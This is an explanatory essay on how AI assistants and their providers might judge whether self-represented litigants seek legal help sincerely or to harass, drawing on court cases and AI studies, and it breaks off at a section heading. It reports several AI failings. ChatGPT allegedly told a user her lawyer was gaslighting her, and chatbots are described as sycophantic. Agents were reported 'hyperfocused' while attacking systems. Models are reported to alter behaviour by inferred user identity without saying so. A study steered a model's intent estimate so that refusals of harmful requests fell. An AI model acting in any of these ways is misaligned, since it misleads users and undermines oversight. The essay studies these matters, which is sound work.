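According to The Decoder, Schiltz wrote that a plaintiff cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to find his claim for him. He ordered staff to shred anything further from Sauve "without any additional notice". If the order covers new suits on other subjects, it is much broader than the Ninth Circuit would allow under *De Long*, though *De Long* does not bind courts in Minnesota. In *Rued v. Hudson*, a judge of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota restricted the plaintiffs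 only on matters relating to one custody dispute, and they could still file about it with a lawyer or with permission.

Sauve's conduct fits stubbornness better than malice. He was living in his car when he told the New York Times that he planned to use AI to produce "SCOTUS-grade" filings, meaning good enough for the US Supreme Court. He seems to believe that better drafting will fix the problem. If he thought he had lost because his first complaint was handwritten and thin, he would have expected a typed one with 50 attachments to correct that.

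An assistant that read the first dismissal could have told him that the court had said it could not hear the case, and had not rejected his writing. It is unknown whether he showed the order to ChatGPT or Claude.

### When lawyers and judges disagree about the route

Many federal suits over state divorces fail under the *Rooker-Feldman* doctrine, which stops federal trial courts from reviewing state court judgments. The loser normally has to appeal through the state courts and can then ask the US Supreme Court to take the case. In a 2025 case in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, a man sued after a state court had held a three-day trial, divided his marital assets and set his parenting time. The federal judge dismissed the suit under this doctrine. A layperson may think a federal court is a higher court that can correct a state one.

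Lawyers also get wrong, or at least disagree about, when a decided matter can be reopened. A woman identified as T. M. agreed to a consent order in a state case involving a Maryland hospital system. Ten days later, according to the US Supreme Court, she and her parents hired new lawyers and sued in federal court, claiming that she had agreed under duress. She also appealed in the state courts, then had that appeal paused to avoid conflicting rulings. In June 2026 the justices held five to four that the federal suit could not go ahead even though the state appeal was unfinished, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Clarify Limits on District Court Review Doctrine* (2026). Since four justices disagreed with the result, the same choice by a self-represented litigant is weak evidence of his motives.

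Trial judges also sometimes apply the doctrine too broadly. After an Illinois court refused new DNA testing to a man convicted of murder, he sued in federal court, arguing that the state's testing law was unconstitutional. A federal judge dismissed the suit as a forbidden review of the state ruling. ISBA's *Chapman v. Burke* (2026) reports that an appeals court reversed that dismissal in August. The Tenth Circuit (2025) likewise revived two suits by Jacob Bellinsky, a divorced father whose grievance, like Sauve's, involved his ex-wife and her lawyer. An assistant that treated every federal suit after a state loss as harassment would have refused to help both men.

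### Appeals after a loss in Australia

Appeals are a lawful way to challenge a decision, so a rise in appeals is not in itself a rise in relitigation. In an article carried by Hindustan Times, Australian researchers linked much of the growth in Federal Court filings to such appeals but gave no figure for the share. They described the appeals as unsuccessful claims working their way up the court system. Some may still have had arguable grounds, which cannot be determined from filing figures alone.

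The researchers also keep a database of cases in which a court or tribunal identified a problem with someone's use of AI. Self-represented litigants account for 81% of its 295 Australian cases. The database leaves out people who used AI without trouble, so it cannot show how often AI leads to a bad appeal.

Their warning about costs is more useful to an assistant. In many Australian tribunals each side pays its own lawyers, but in the Federal Court the loser often pays the winner's costs too. A worker who lost at a tribunal without paying the employer anything may not realise that he could have to pay the employer's legal costs if he appeals and loses.

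An assistant can also produce grounds of appeal where none exist. Swaab's *AI Slop v Fair Work Commission* (2026) describes how Emmanuel Tischler appealed after losing an unfair dismissal case at the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. His first notice of appeal had a few short paragraphs and identified no error. He then pasted the decision into Google AI and filed a revised notice with nine grounds. The appeal panel found none of them arguable. Some were based on passages where the commissioner was summarising the evidence, not stating conclusions. Tischler had chosen the proper route and told the panel how he had written the notice. He needed an assistant that could read the decision and tell him if it found no error.

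A former Uber driver went much further. Uber had removed him from its app in September 2025 after complaints from customers, and he challenged the removal at the Fair Work Commission. Head Topics' *Judge Orders Uber Driver to Pay Costs After AI-Generated Appeal Dismissed* describes what he did after losing:

- He appealed to the commission's full bench, which refused the appeal.
- He sent the commission long AI-drafted emails, and kept sending them after it asked him to stop.
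- He asked a different panel to revoke the refusal, but repeated his original arguments about his removal.
- He asked the Federal Court to overturn the full bench's decision, and again argued partly about the first hearing, which the court was not reviewing.

The driver's first appeal was an ordinary use of the system, but his request to revoke the refusal no longer addressed the decision against him. Justice Perram called the driver's underlying argument "quasi-legal nonsense" and blamed the language model for it, though he credited the driver with properly disclosing that he had used one. He ordered the driver to pay all of Uber's legal costs. The full bench had also suspected that a language model was keeping the dispute alive. The driver wanted his job back throughout, so his persistence is not good evidence that he wanted to burden Uber, but the emails he sent after the commission's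 request are harder to excuse.

People who persist with AI's help sometimes win. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) reports on a custody case that Amr Abouelmagd and his ex-wife took to the US Supreme Court without lawyers. Abouelmagd won, having relied partly on ChatGPT to write his many motions and objections. Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* mentions a Macquarie University lecturer who used AI to win a case against his employer's lawyers.

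### Continuing after a clear explanation

The worker in that article's title is Sadnan Khan, a former store assistant at the supermarket chain Aldi. Although he was bringing his first claim rather than reopening an old one, his case is a good test of what a litigant should know once someone has explained the problem.

Khan started work on 29 September 2025. On 26 March 2026, three days before he would have completed six months, Aldi told him it was dismissing him. A worker needs six months' employment to claim unfair dismissal from a large employer, and the period ends on the day the worker hears of the dismissal. Khan filed his claim that night. His AI-drafted papers argued that his employment had continued into April.

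HCAMag's *Worker must pay ALDI's costs after running dismissal claim on AI* describes the warnings Khan received. Two days after he filed, commission staff told him the tribunal might lack the power to hear his case. On 31 July Deputy President Michael Easton emailed him twice, explained in plain English why the April date did not matter, invited him to withdraw and warned him about costs. Khan replied with more AI-drafted submissions on the same point. At the hearing on 5 August he conceded he was ineligible.

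Easton ordered Khan to pay A$1,230, the maximum allowed for the six hours of legal work on the hearing. Neilson (2026) reports in *AI dependence results in 'very rare' costs order for fired ALDI employee* that Easton found Khan had acted unreasonably by continuing once it "should have been clear on his own version of events" that he could not win. Easton did not find that Khan meant to harass Aldi. He thought that if Khan had properly read the emails himself and compared them with the AI's arguments, he would have seen that the arguments were wrong and stopped.

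According to Hall & Wilcox's *Self-represented litigant makes an AI-generated claim and is ordered to pay Aldi’s* (2026), Easton hoped the order would deter others in the same position. A commission official told an Australian Senate committee that around 40% to 50% of people in early research reported that AI had been used for their application, so many could be at risk. From 20 October 2026, the commission will require people to disclose any use of AI and declare that they have checked their documents.

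An explanation from the tribunal carries more weight than one from the opponent. In the Fair Work Commission's *Vivek Singha v Metal Manufactures Pty Limited* (2025), a worker who earned too much to bring his claim had to pay costs partly because he continued after the commission told him about the relevant case law. Another Fair Work Commission decision (2026) quotes a letter in which an employer told a worker he was ineligible, invited him to drop the case and threatened to seek costs. A worker has reason to distrust such a letter even if it is right, because the employer benefits if he gives up.

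Trying again after a clear refusal is better evidence of harassing intent than a first attempt, because explaining the refusal should stop a larger share of sincere people than of harassers. Suppose that 100 sincere people and 10 harassers file suits that preclusion bars, and a judge explains why to all of them. If that stops 80 of the sincere people but only two harassers, 20 sincere people and eight harassers come back. In this invented example, the share of harassers rises from 9% to 29%, though most of those who return are still sincere.

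The judge's explanation works less well if people take it back to a chatbot that encourages them. The Australian researchers describe chatbots as much more sycophantic than humans, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. If an assistant's encouragement means that the explanation stops only 50 of the 100 sincere people, harassers make up just 14% of those who return. Some of the apparent defiance would then be due to the assistant.

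A refusal can also show that someone understood why they lost only if it explained the reason. A judge may deny a motion in one line, and even a full ruling may depend on a phrase such as "lack of subject-matter jurisdiction" that means nothing to the person who lost. An assistant can explain the reason in plain words and ask the user how the new filing addresses it. If the tenant in the heating case replies that the judge never considered fraud, she has misunderstood claim preclusion, and the assistant can explain it again. If she replies that she knows the suit is barred but the landlord will still have to pay someone to answer it, she understands the rule and is using the expense of responding to hurt him.

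## What could ChatGPT have known in the case of Nippon Life against OpenAI?

One lawsuit already depends on what a user told an assistant about a closed case. In a complaint filed in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, Nippon Life (2026), an American insurer with a Japanese parent, alleges that ChatGPT helped Graciela Dela Torre break a settlement and then harass the company with dozens of filings. The insurer seeks $300,000 from OpenAI to cover its costs and $10 million in punitive damages.

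No court has tested this account. Dela Torre is not a party to the suit, so she has no formal chance to answer the insurer's allegations about her motives. One of the lawyers listed at the end of the complaint is an in-house lawyer she had accused of forgery. The complaint's text paraphrases her chats without quoting any, and Bayles (2026), in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, found it unclear how Nippon Life had learned of the chats.

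One point in dispute is whether software can "know" anything in the legal sense. But to judge the signs of harassing intent, it is enough to establish what information the user's conversations with ChatGPT contained, and when.

### The settlement and the lawyer's letter

Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, whose group policy with Nippon Life covered employees for long-term disability. According to the complaint, she claimed benefits in July 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and the insurer approved her claim eight days later. It stopped paying in November 2021 because it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued in December 2022. The two sides settled on 2 January 2024, and she gave up all claims, known or unknown, connected with the policy. The insurer paid her, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice on 24 January.

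On 3 January 2025 she allegedly wrote to her lawyer that the settlement might rest on errors or missing documents and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied on 7 January that there had been no such errors, that she had signed a release, and that the case could not be reopened. Nippon Life says she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, and she fired her lawyers.

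If this is accurate, the conversation contained the two most important legal facts from the first day, the release and the dismissal with prejudice. Those facts were enough for ChatGPT to warn her that she would probably lose, but they were very little evidence of harassing intent. She wanted to reopen a settled case, but she had brought only one suit, and Nippon Life does not allege that she told ChatGPT she wanted to punish anyone. Her grievance at that point was at least as much with her own lawyer as with the insurer.

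The dates also weaken the claim that ChatGPT induced her to break the settlement. By Nippon Life's own chronology, she already wanted to reopen the case on 3 January, four days before she allegedly asked ChatGPT about it. The idea seems to have been hers, though ChatGPT may well have strengthened her view and given her the means to act on it.

### A motion with two days to spare

Dela Torre filed her motion to reopen on 22 January 2025. ChatGPT had allegedly drafted it under Rule 60(b), on two grounds that both have a one-year limit. The court had dismissed the case on 24 January 2024, so she appears to have filed two days before the deadline. She was still in time even if the year ran from 23 January 2024, when the lawyers filed their joint request for dismissal. Nippon Life does not argue that the motion was late.

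The lawyer had therefore slightly overstated the point in telling her that the case could not be reopened. She had a lawful way to ask, the deadline had not passed, and no judge had yet refused her. She also had something that might count as new. According to the complaint, she said in her motion that her former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she learned some of the terms only when she received the agreement later. If that happened, she had a serious reason to be upset.

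Both grounds still had weaknesses that an assistant could have spotted from her own account. The misconduct rule covers the opposing party, but she was blaming her own lawyers. The late delivery of the agreement could help her only if she had been unable to raise it sooner, and the complaint does not give the delivery date. An assistant could have asked for the date and then told her whether she had an argument, and that a grievance against her lawyers might belong somewhere else.

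She had clearly begun filing heavily before the ruling. Nippon Life counts 21 more motions, one subpoena (a formal demand for documents or testimony) and eight notices or statements in the first suit, all allegedly drafted by ChatGPT. It doesn't separate those filed before the ruling from any filed after, but her motion was entry 37 in the court's log and the ruling, only 22 days later, was entry 94. Some of the entries in between must be the court's or the insurer's.

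### The judge's refusal and the second suit

On 13 February 2025 the judge denied the motion. Nippon Life quotes the judge as writing that Dela Torre had filed it because of "second thoughts" about the settlement, which were "not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". According to Nippon Life, the judge also held that the settlement was valid and enforceable.

In the ruling, a judge with no stake in the dispute gave her an explanation that a layperson could follow. The ruling is also the only judicial statement about her motives that Nippon Life quotes, and in it the judge attributed the motion to regret. Regret is an ordinary reason to want to undo a bargain, and is unrelated to wanting to make the insurer pay its lawyers.

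The day before the ruling, Dela Torre had sued two other companies, Davies Life & Health and Allsup, over matters that included her Social Security disability benefits. On 10 March she amended that complaint to add Nippon Life as a defendant, again allegedly with ChatGPT's help. Nippon Life describes the claims against it in one place as claims she had raised before and in another as new claims about the same policy. The release, as Nippon Life describes it, would cover both kinds of claim.

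The evidence had changed by March. In January she was trying a lawful route that nobody had yet ruled out, but now she was suing the same insurer a second time, over claims that a judge had just held she could not revive. She still had a few days to appeal that ruling, and the complaint mentions no appeal. Two of the three main signs, repeated suits and a return to a decided matter, were now present, and it was harder to suppose that nobody had explained the problem to her. She may still have misunderstood, since a layperson could easily think that a ruling against reopening the old case left her free to start a new one.

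Nippon Life alleges that Dela Torre told ChatGPT about the settlement and the closed case in January, but not that she showed it the February ruling. Nippon Life also says ChatGPT draws on earlier messages in the same chat, but doesn't say whether she used one long chat or dozens of new ones. In a new chat, a request to add a defendant to the suit against Davies and Allsup could have looked routine. An assistant could have found the problem by asking whether she had ever sued or settled with the company she was adding.

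Nippon Life also gives a reason for the amendment that fits badly with revenge. It calls the amendment a tactic to "manufacture subject matter jurisdiction", which means giving the federal court the power to hear the case. A plaintiff who adds a defendant for that reason is trying to keep her lawsuit alive. That is a poor reason to bring an insurer back into court, but it would show that she cared about the result. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Nippon Life's claim in the next sentence that the amendment had no purpose except to prolong the litigation, harass the company and burden the courts.

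### Fifty-seven filings

Nippon Life lists 44 motions, memorandums, demands, petitions and requests filed in the second suit between 10 March 2025 and its own complaint a year later. It separately lists 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without evidence because nobody could reasonably dispute it. One document appears on both lists, so the total is 57.

That is about one a week on average, but the docket numbers suggest that 27 of the 57 reached the court between 8 and 30 July 2025, more than one a day. The insurer was then trying to move the dispute to arbitration, where a private tribunal decides instead of a judge, and Dela Torre was resisting. Some of the July filings were therefore about a step the insurer had taken.

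Nippon Life singles out several filings from both suits as improper. An assistant would have needed different information to notice the problem with each one.

| Date in 2025 | What Dela Torre allegedly filed | What would have revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | A subpoena demanding surveillance records and legal communications from the insurer within five days | The fact that the case was closed, which she had allegedly told ChatGPT |
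| 7 February | A motion to bring in a senior executive so that she could question him | The same fact, and the executive's lack of involvement in her claim |
| 11 April | A request for judicial notice that regulators in New York and Japan had penalised the insurer | The regulators' orders, which Nippon Life says she misdescribed or which concerned other companies |
| 8 July | A motion demanding medical proof from the insurer's lawyer, who had asked for more time after an accident | The judge's order, which had already granted the extra time |
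| 26 and 30 July | Filings that accused the same lawyer of forgery and asked for a hearing about it | Postal records, photographs and her own earlier filings about the delivery of the arbitration demand |

The February filings were the easiest to catch. A person can't normally demand documents in a case that a court has dismissed, and an assistant with access to the January conversation could have told her so. But the subject of the subpoena was not strange, because a claimant who lost her benefits has an obvious reason to ask whether the insurer had her watched and what it saw.

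The 8 July motion is better evidence of hostility. Medical proof of the lawyer's injuries could not help her win her benefits, and the judge had already decided the point. She compared his injuries with her own chronic pain and nerve damage, and complained that the court had not treated her limitations with the same respect. Nippon Life calls this vindictive. She may also have felt that the court believed a lawyer about his health and did not believe her. Either way, an assistant that saw both the order and the request should have declined to draft the motion, because granting it could no longer affect the case.

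By the end of July, an assistant with all these papers would have had good evidence that she was imposing a large burden for little purpose. Nippon Life puts its costs and legal fees at about $300,000. An assistant that drafted each document separately would have seen a heading and a list of reasons each time, and most of the documents would have looked like ordinary court papers.

### Anger and "financial starvation"

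Abuse of process in Illinois requires an ulterior motive as well as an improper act, so Nippon Life's lawyers had to identify Dela Torre's motive, which they say was revenge. They describe a "deep and escalating anger" in her filings, and cite as evidence that she repeatedly calls herself a "disabled pro se litigant", describes neurological and cognitive impairments, and accuses the insurer of "financial starvation". Nippon Life reads these statements as attempts to cast it as the villain in a story about her suffering.

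A person who sincerely believed that an insurer had wrongly cut off her disability benefits would write much the same things. She would mention her disability because the benefits depended on it, and poverty because she would expect it after losing benefits meant to replace her income. If she had also lost or fired her lawyer, she might mention being on her own whenever she asked a judge for patience. An assistant that treated these statements as signs of malice would flag many people with disability claims.

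Nippon Life objects that no formal determination supports what she says about her disability, but by its own account it approved her claim in 2019, and she received benefits for more than two years. That approval concerned her hands and elbows, so it doesn't confirm the cognitive problems she mentions later, but it makes her use of the word "disabled" understandable. Nippon Life itself relies on the same ailments in its case against OpenAI, arguing that a layperson who "purportedly" has trouble with her hands and elbows could not have filed so much without ChatGPT.

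In the rest of the section on motive, Nippon Life infers her intent from the lack of merit in her filings. It argues that she kept attacking a settlement that a judge had upheld, and that this shows "not a legal misunderstanding" but a refusal to let go of her anger. It adds that she acknowledged the settlement was "final and enforceable". That phrase comes from a filing whose docket number places it in the second half of July 2025, after most of the motions Nippon Life lists. Without the surrounding sentences, it is hard to know what she was conceding or why.

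One allegation, if true, would count heavily against her honesty. On 22 July she allegedly told the American Arbitration Association, which was handling the arbitration, by email that the court had granted her request for judicial notice of the regulatory penalties, when the court had declined it. A false statement like that is serious misconduct, but she was using it to stop the arbitration, so she may have made it because she wanted to win.

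Little is available from Dela Torre herself, who did not respond when Bayles asked for comment. Bayles quotes a court filing from September 2025 in which she complained that Nippon Life was "demanding access to my private login credentials" in pursuit of a $10 million claim against OpenAI. She wrote that the claim targeted a tool that helps people like her use the legal system without a lawyer. In the filing, she seems to think she is being denied help, and nothing in it suggests that she enjoyed the insurer's expense. But she wrote it for a judge during a dispute about her chats, so it can't settle what her intent was.

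Nippon Life's complaint does not quote her telling ChatGPT or anyone else that she wanted to run up the insurer's costs, and it mentions no filing restriction or penalty against her. The lack of such a quotation would favour her if the insurer had all her chats, but it may have seen only a few. On the published evidence, distress and a fixed belief that she had been cheated explain her conduct at least as well as revenge does, although the July filings could reflect some of both.

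### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit in May 2026. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that it was up to the judge in her own cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarises a related point, that Nippon Life should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT.

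Leaving the judgment to a court has some merit, because the court has the whole record and has heard both sides. The judge in the first case needed only three weeks to reject the motion to reopen. But the insurer had to pay its lawyers during those weeks, and the right to represent oneself does not include a right to have every motion drafted on request.

OpenAI's other main argument, which Kalish (2026) quotes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, is that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent" under the law. On this account, ChatGPT only predicts likely words from patterns in text. Kalish thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent, because it also promotes ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice. But the two positions are compatible, since a tool can be useful without intending anything. Whether or not a court would call it knowledge,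 ChatGPT could have used the lawyer's letter in an answer if the letter was in the conversation.

Nippon Life replied that OpenAI is the defendant and is responsible for its tool. It argued that the way OpenAI trained the model showed an intent to interfere with the settlement. It also cited legal scholars who found that AI agents show behaviour the law associates with intent, such as persistence and adapting a strategy. OpenAI answered that persistence is not enough and that the question is whether the AI desired the outcome. Nippon Life has since cited OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which described agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The report is weak evidence about what happened in Dela Torre's chats, because those agents were attacking computer systems during a security evaluation, about 18 months after she uploaded her lawyer's letter to a chatbot.

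Nippon Life's more concrete argument is that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them. Its complaint describes automated systems that look for harmful or prohibited content, tools that detect suspicious patterns of use, and human reviewers who check the quality of answers. These systems could in principle have detected a pattern that a single chat did not show, such as one account producing dozens of motions against one company. But storing a conversation does not mean anyone read it, and neither the complaint nor Kalish's account of the reply mentions a reviewer who read the user's chats.

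Detection was even less likely because, by Nippon Life's own account, OpenAI's terms did not prohibit people from using ChatGPT for legal advice or drafting until 29 October 2025. Before then, a monitor that searched for violations would have had no reason to flag a motion to reopen a disability case. It would have needed a separate test for harassment, and for most of 2025 that test would have had to work on polished legal drafts from a woman who, as far as the complaint's text shows, never wrote that she wanted to cause harm.

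*GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) quotes Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specialises in AI, who blames OpenAI's design for having no "refusal architecture" for legal advice. A system that refused all requests for legal advice would have spared the insurer much of the paperwork, but it would also have turned Dela Torre away on 22 January 2025, when she had two days left to use a procedure that the federal rules provide.

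Kalish described the case as still pending on 9 October 2026 and reported no ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss. The court could rule on it without deciding why Dela Torre filed so much. It could let the suit proceed without finding that she wanted revenge, or dismiss it because the law does not hold OpenAI responsible, whatever she wanted.

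## How well can a language model infer why a user wants legal help?

An assistant can infer more about a user's motive when it can see more of what the user has said. If the second tenant opens a new chat and asks only for a complaint over his $1,800 deposit, the request gives no sign that he wants his landlord to spend a year paying a lawyer. But if he said last week that he had turned down the full amount to keep the case going, an assistant with access to that conversation has strong evidence of his purpose.

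### What an assistant, its provider and a court can see

Some assistants remember earlier chats, read uploaded papers and search public court records. The assistant's provider can review a user's whole account. A court has both sides' papers and can make people answer questions.

| Evidence | Assistant in one chat | Provider reviewing the account | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's reasons in his own words | If he mentions them | If he mentions them in any chat | Rarely, unless he testifies or the landlord has his messages |
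| The landlord's account | Only what the user repeats or uploads | Only what the user repeats or uploads | Yes, once the landlord responds |
| Earlier lawsuits | If the user mentions them or a search finds them | Any that he discussed in that account | Yes, from court records and from the landlord |
| Amount of drafting | This chat | Every chat, including drafts he never filed | Only what he files |
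| Answers under questioning by the landlord's side | No | No | Sometimes, at a hearing or deposition |

A search of court records may show that the user has sued his landlord three times, but a list of cases usually won't show why he sued. The search may also return someone else's cases, and the assistant may not know the user's name.

Court orders can make the assistant's view of a dispute more one-sided. Parties to a lawsuit often have to give each other confidential papers, and a judge may issue a protective order that limits what the recipient can do with them. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado told a self-represented man suing his former employer for discrimination not to put the company's confidential information into standard ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or similar tools. The company says it interviewed or took statements from more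 than 30 witnesses before dismissing him. If it marks those statements confidential, he can't paste them into these tools, and the assistant has to rely on his version of events.

An AI agent that can open files on the user's computer may have access to more information, but protective orders can restrict that access too. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case that Airbnb brought against Alan Tillman, who represented himself. Tillman let OpenAI's Codex program read files that included Airbnb's confidential papers, and he conceded that it had reviewed an expert's report. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. In December 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to it, and that Tillman had broken the protective order by not first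 certifying the required safeguards.

A provider that reviews a whole account could connect requests made in separate chats, but the number of drafts in an account is even harder to interpret than the number of filings in a court. A legal aid volunteer may draft complaints for twenty tenants of the same landlord, family members may share a login, and many drafts never reach a court.

Such a review would also have software, and sometimes staff, examine what people say about their health, money and families while they prepare a case. Deleting a chat doesn't always remove it. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) reports that in May 2025 a magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete.

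### Whether an opponent can read the chats

Before a trial, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Two American rules might exempt a user's chats. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for getting or giving legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit, so that the other side can't simply read it.

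On 10 February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results about AI chats. In New York, Judge Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read about 31 documents recording conversations between Claude and Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Heppner had lawyers, but he used Claude on his own initiative to outline a possible defence. Rakoff explained his ruling a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents because Claude is not a lawyer, and its maker's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' chats and to disclose personal data in disputes even without a subpoena. The documents were not work product either, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude.

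In Michigan, the magistrate judge in *Warner v. Gilbarco* refused to let a company investigate how a self-represented plaintiff had used ChatGPT. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026), the judge held that work-product protection also covers material that a party prepares without a lawyer. Disclosing work product to an opponent can end the protection, but the judge reasoned that generative AI programs are "tools, not persons".

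Most later rulings on self-represented litigants have followed Michigan's approach. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell pointed out that the federal civil rule protects material prepared by a "party", and that a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate. She also thought people could reasonably expect some privacy when using chatbots, since companies design them to invite candour. The plaintiff still had to name any tool he had used with confidential information. Charlotin's *AI Discovery*, a database of such rulings, lists a New Mexico case that adopted her reasoning three weeks later. In June a Texas judge privately read a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations to check what they were, then protected them under state rules (Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026)).

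*Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026), a New York state court decision, is the case closest to the problem of harassment. The plaintiffs in a business dispute accused John Recchio, a self-represented defendant, of a "campaign of harassing communications and frivolous filings". They subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts and answers behind his court papers and any chats about them or the case. They also asked the judge to stop him from filing anything more without permission.

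Judge Fischer found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive and cancelled the subpoena. She did not impose the filing restriction, but she warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and could lead to penalties. The court never saw what Recchio told ChatGPT. If he had said that he wanted to wear the plaintiffs down, that would have been the best evidence of his intent, but the plaintiffs' accusation doesn't show that he said so.

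The protection has limits. A self-represented litigant still can't claim attorney-client privilege for a chat with software. According to Charlotin, a woman suing Delta Air Lines tried this after admitting she had consulted ChatGPT while answering questions under oath. The judge rejected the claim and told her to answer without AI. In New York, an opponent can obtain even protected material by showing a substantial need for it and no practical way to get the equivalent. In a suit for abuse of process, where motive is part of the case, a plaintiff could plausibly argue that only the chats would reveal it. Katten adds that a party who relies on AI outputs in a court filing may have to hand over the related prompts.

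Gunderson Dettmer describes these rulings as narrow, specific to their facts and mostly made by trial courts, so a user can't be sure which rule a judge will apply. Lawyers have begun quoting companies' AI chats in court as direct evidence of motive and intent. Vyas (2026) argues in *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* that work-product protection should cover both what self-represented litigants tell an AI assistant and what it answers.

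This uncertainty gives users a reason to say less. A harasser may not mention his purpose, but a sincere tenant may also leave out that she did burn the carpet, and the assistant will then give her worse advice. Stronger protection would probably make both more candid. Under any rule, users who know which remarks count against them can omit those remarks, so detection works best on people who are not guarding what they say.

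A provider that scores users for harassing intent would create another document that those users' opponents in court could demand. Work-product protection covers what a litigant prepares for a case, and a company's own note that an account looks like a harasser's is hard to fit into that description. If a court ordered OpenAI to produce such a note, the landlord's lawyer could present an automated guess as evidence of the tenant's character.

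### A model's own estimate of its user

A language model can estimate its user's intent without being asked, and that estimate can affect whether it refuses. The best evidence comes from *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of three small open models. The researchers wanted to find what each model inferred about the user, then change that inference and observe the effect.

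They started with about 58,000 conversations, of which roughly 27,000 were real chats and 31,000 were adversarial prompts from a safety dataset. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers show the model a conversation c and ask multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as education, emotional state and intent. For intent, one version offers "good-faith" and "abusive" as answers. They record the probability that the model gives each answer, and average over different wordings and orders. The result for attribute a is b_a(c).
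2. They take the long list of numbers that represents the conversation inside the model, h(c), and compress it to 128 numbers with a matrix A: v(c) = A h(c).
3. They ask a second copy of the model the same questions without showing it the conversation. A matrix B adds the compressed numbers to that copy's internal state: h′ = h + B v(c).
4. They adjust A and B, and leave the model itself unchanged, until the second copy's answers come as close as possible to b_a(c).

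The second copy never receives the conversation, so anything specific it gets right about the user must come from the 128 numbers. The researchers can also edit those numbers. To make a user seem well-meaning, they take the average difference between users the model rated benign and users it rated adversarial, and add it to the model's internal state.

The researchers tested the link with refusal on one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B. For 390 questions from a set of forbidden requests, the user's position on the line from adversarial to benign predicted whether the model would refuse with 88% accuracy. This doesn't show that the model's estimate of the user affects refusals, because a dangerous question could make the user look worse and also cause the refusal directly. So the researchers kept a set of harmful requests the same and changed only the estimate. When they moved it towards benign,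 refusals fell from 98% to 62%. Random changes of the same size had a much weaker effect, and changing the user's apparent gender had only slightly more effect than the random changes.

This is good evidence that Llama-3.1-8B's estimate of intent affects its refusals, but it does not show that the estimate is right. Holmov and colleagues used the model's own answers as the standard, so their method counts as successful even when the model wrongly estimates that a sincere user is abusive, as long as the method recovers that estimate. They also warn that the extracted profiles "should not be used to make decisions about individuals". It is still unclear whether much larger models work the same way.

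In all three models tested, the direction from adversarial to benign intent almost coincided with the directions from hostile to conversational, from sceptical about AI to trusting, and from low to high tolerance of AI errors. The average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. A tenant who swears about her landlord and doubts the assistant's advice might therefore register as adversarial, even if she only wants her deposit back.

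The overlap may come partly from the data. More than half of the conversations were adversarial prompts, and if a model rated their writers as hostile, sceptical and ill-intentioned, each direction would partly measure the difference between those prompts and ordinary chats. The overlap also makes the refusal experiment harder to interpret. Moving the estimate towards benign intent would have made the user seem friendlier and more trusting too, and any of those changes could have reduced refusals.

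"Adversarial" also means something different here from harassing intent. The second tenant can be polite to the assistant, honest about the facts and grateful for the help, and still want to ruin his landlord. The researchers found that the models' default estimate, held with high confidence, was that a user is benign. That is a reasonable starting point when most users are sincere, but it means a courteous request to draft a sixth motion may not change the estimate at all.

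### Classifiers and written questions

A provider can also use a classifier, a separate model that reads a request or a conversation and returns a score. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, then choose the score that triggers an alert. Experts can label many requests about weapons or malware from the text alone, but to label requests for help with harassing litigation, they would need to know why each person sued.

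Court rulings are unreliable labels for harassing intent because courts often call people vexatious without deciding what motivated them. A classifier trained on those rulings would learn to group sincere but persistent litigants like Safir with people who sued out of spite. It would also learn from finished court papers, which an assistant may have polished, even though its task is to judge the conversation that came before them.

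The other approach is to give a capable model the entire conversation and a list of written questions. These might cover whether the landlord has offered the full amount, why the user refused, whether a judge has already ruled on the point, and what the user expects the next motion to achieve. A developer can require the model to quote the sentence behind each answer and to write "not stated" where the conversation doesn't provide one. This suits the task better than a single score because most of the useful evidence is in how facts relate to each other, such as an offer and the user's reason for refusing it.

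A reviewer can check a quotation against the conversation, but the model's explanation may leave out what influenced its judgment. Holmov and colleagues cite Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, who found in 2026 that advanced models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is, while rarely mentioning it. A model could quote an innocent sentence about legal fees when the user's angry tone had changed its judgment. Rewriting the conversation in a neutral tone and running the same questions again would be a simple test.

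### How recent tests treat unclear requests

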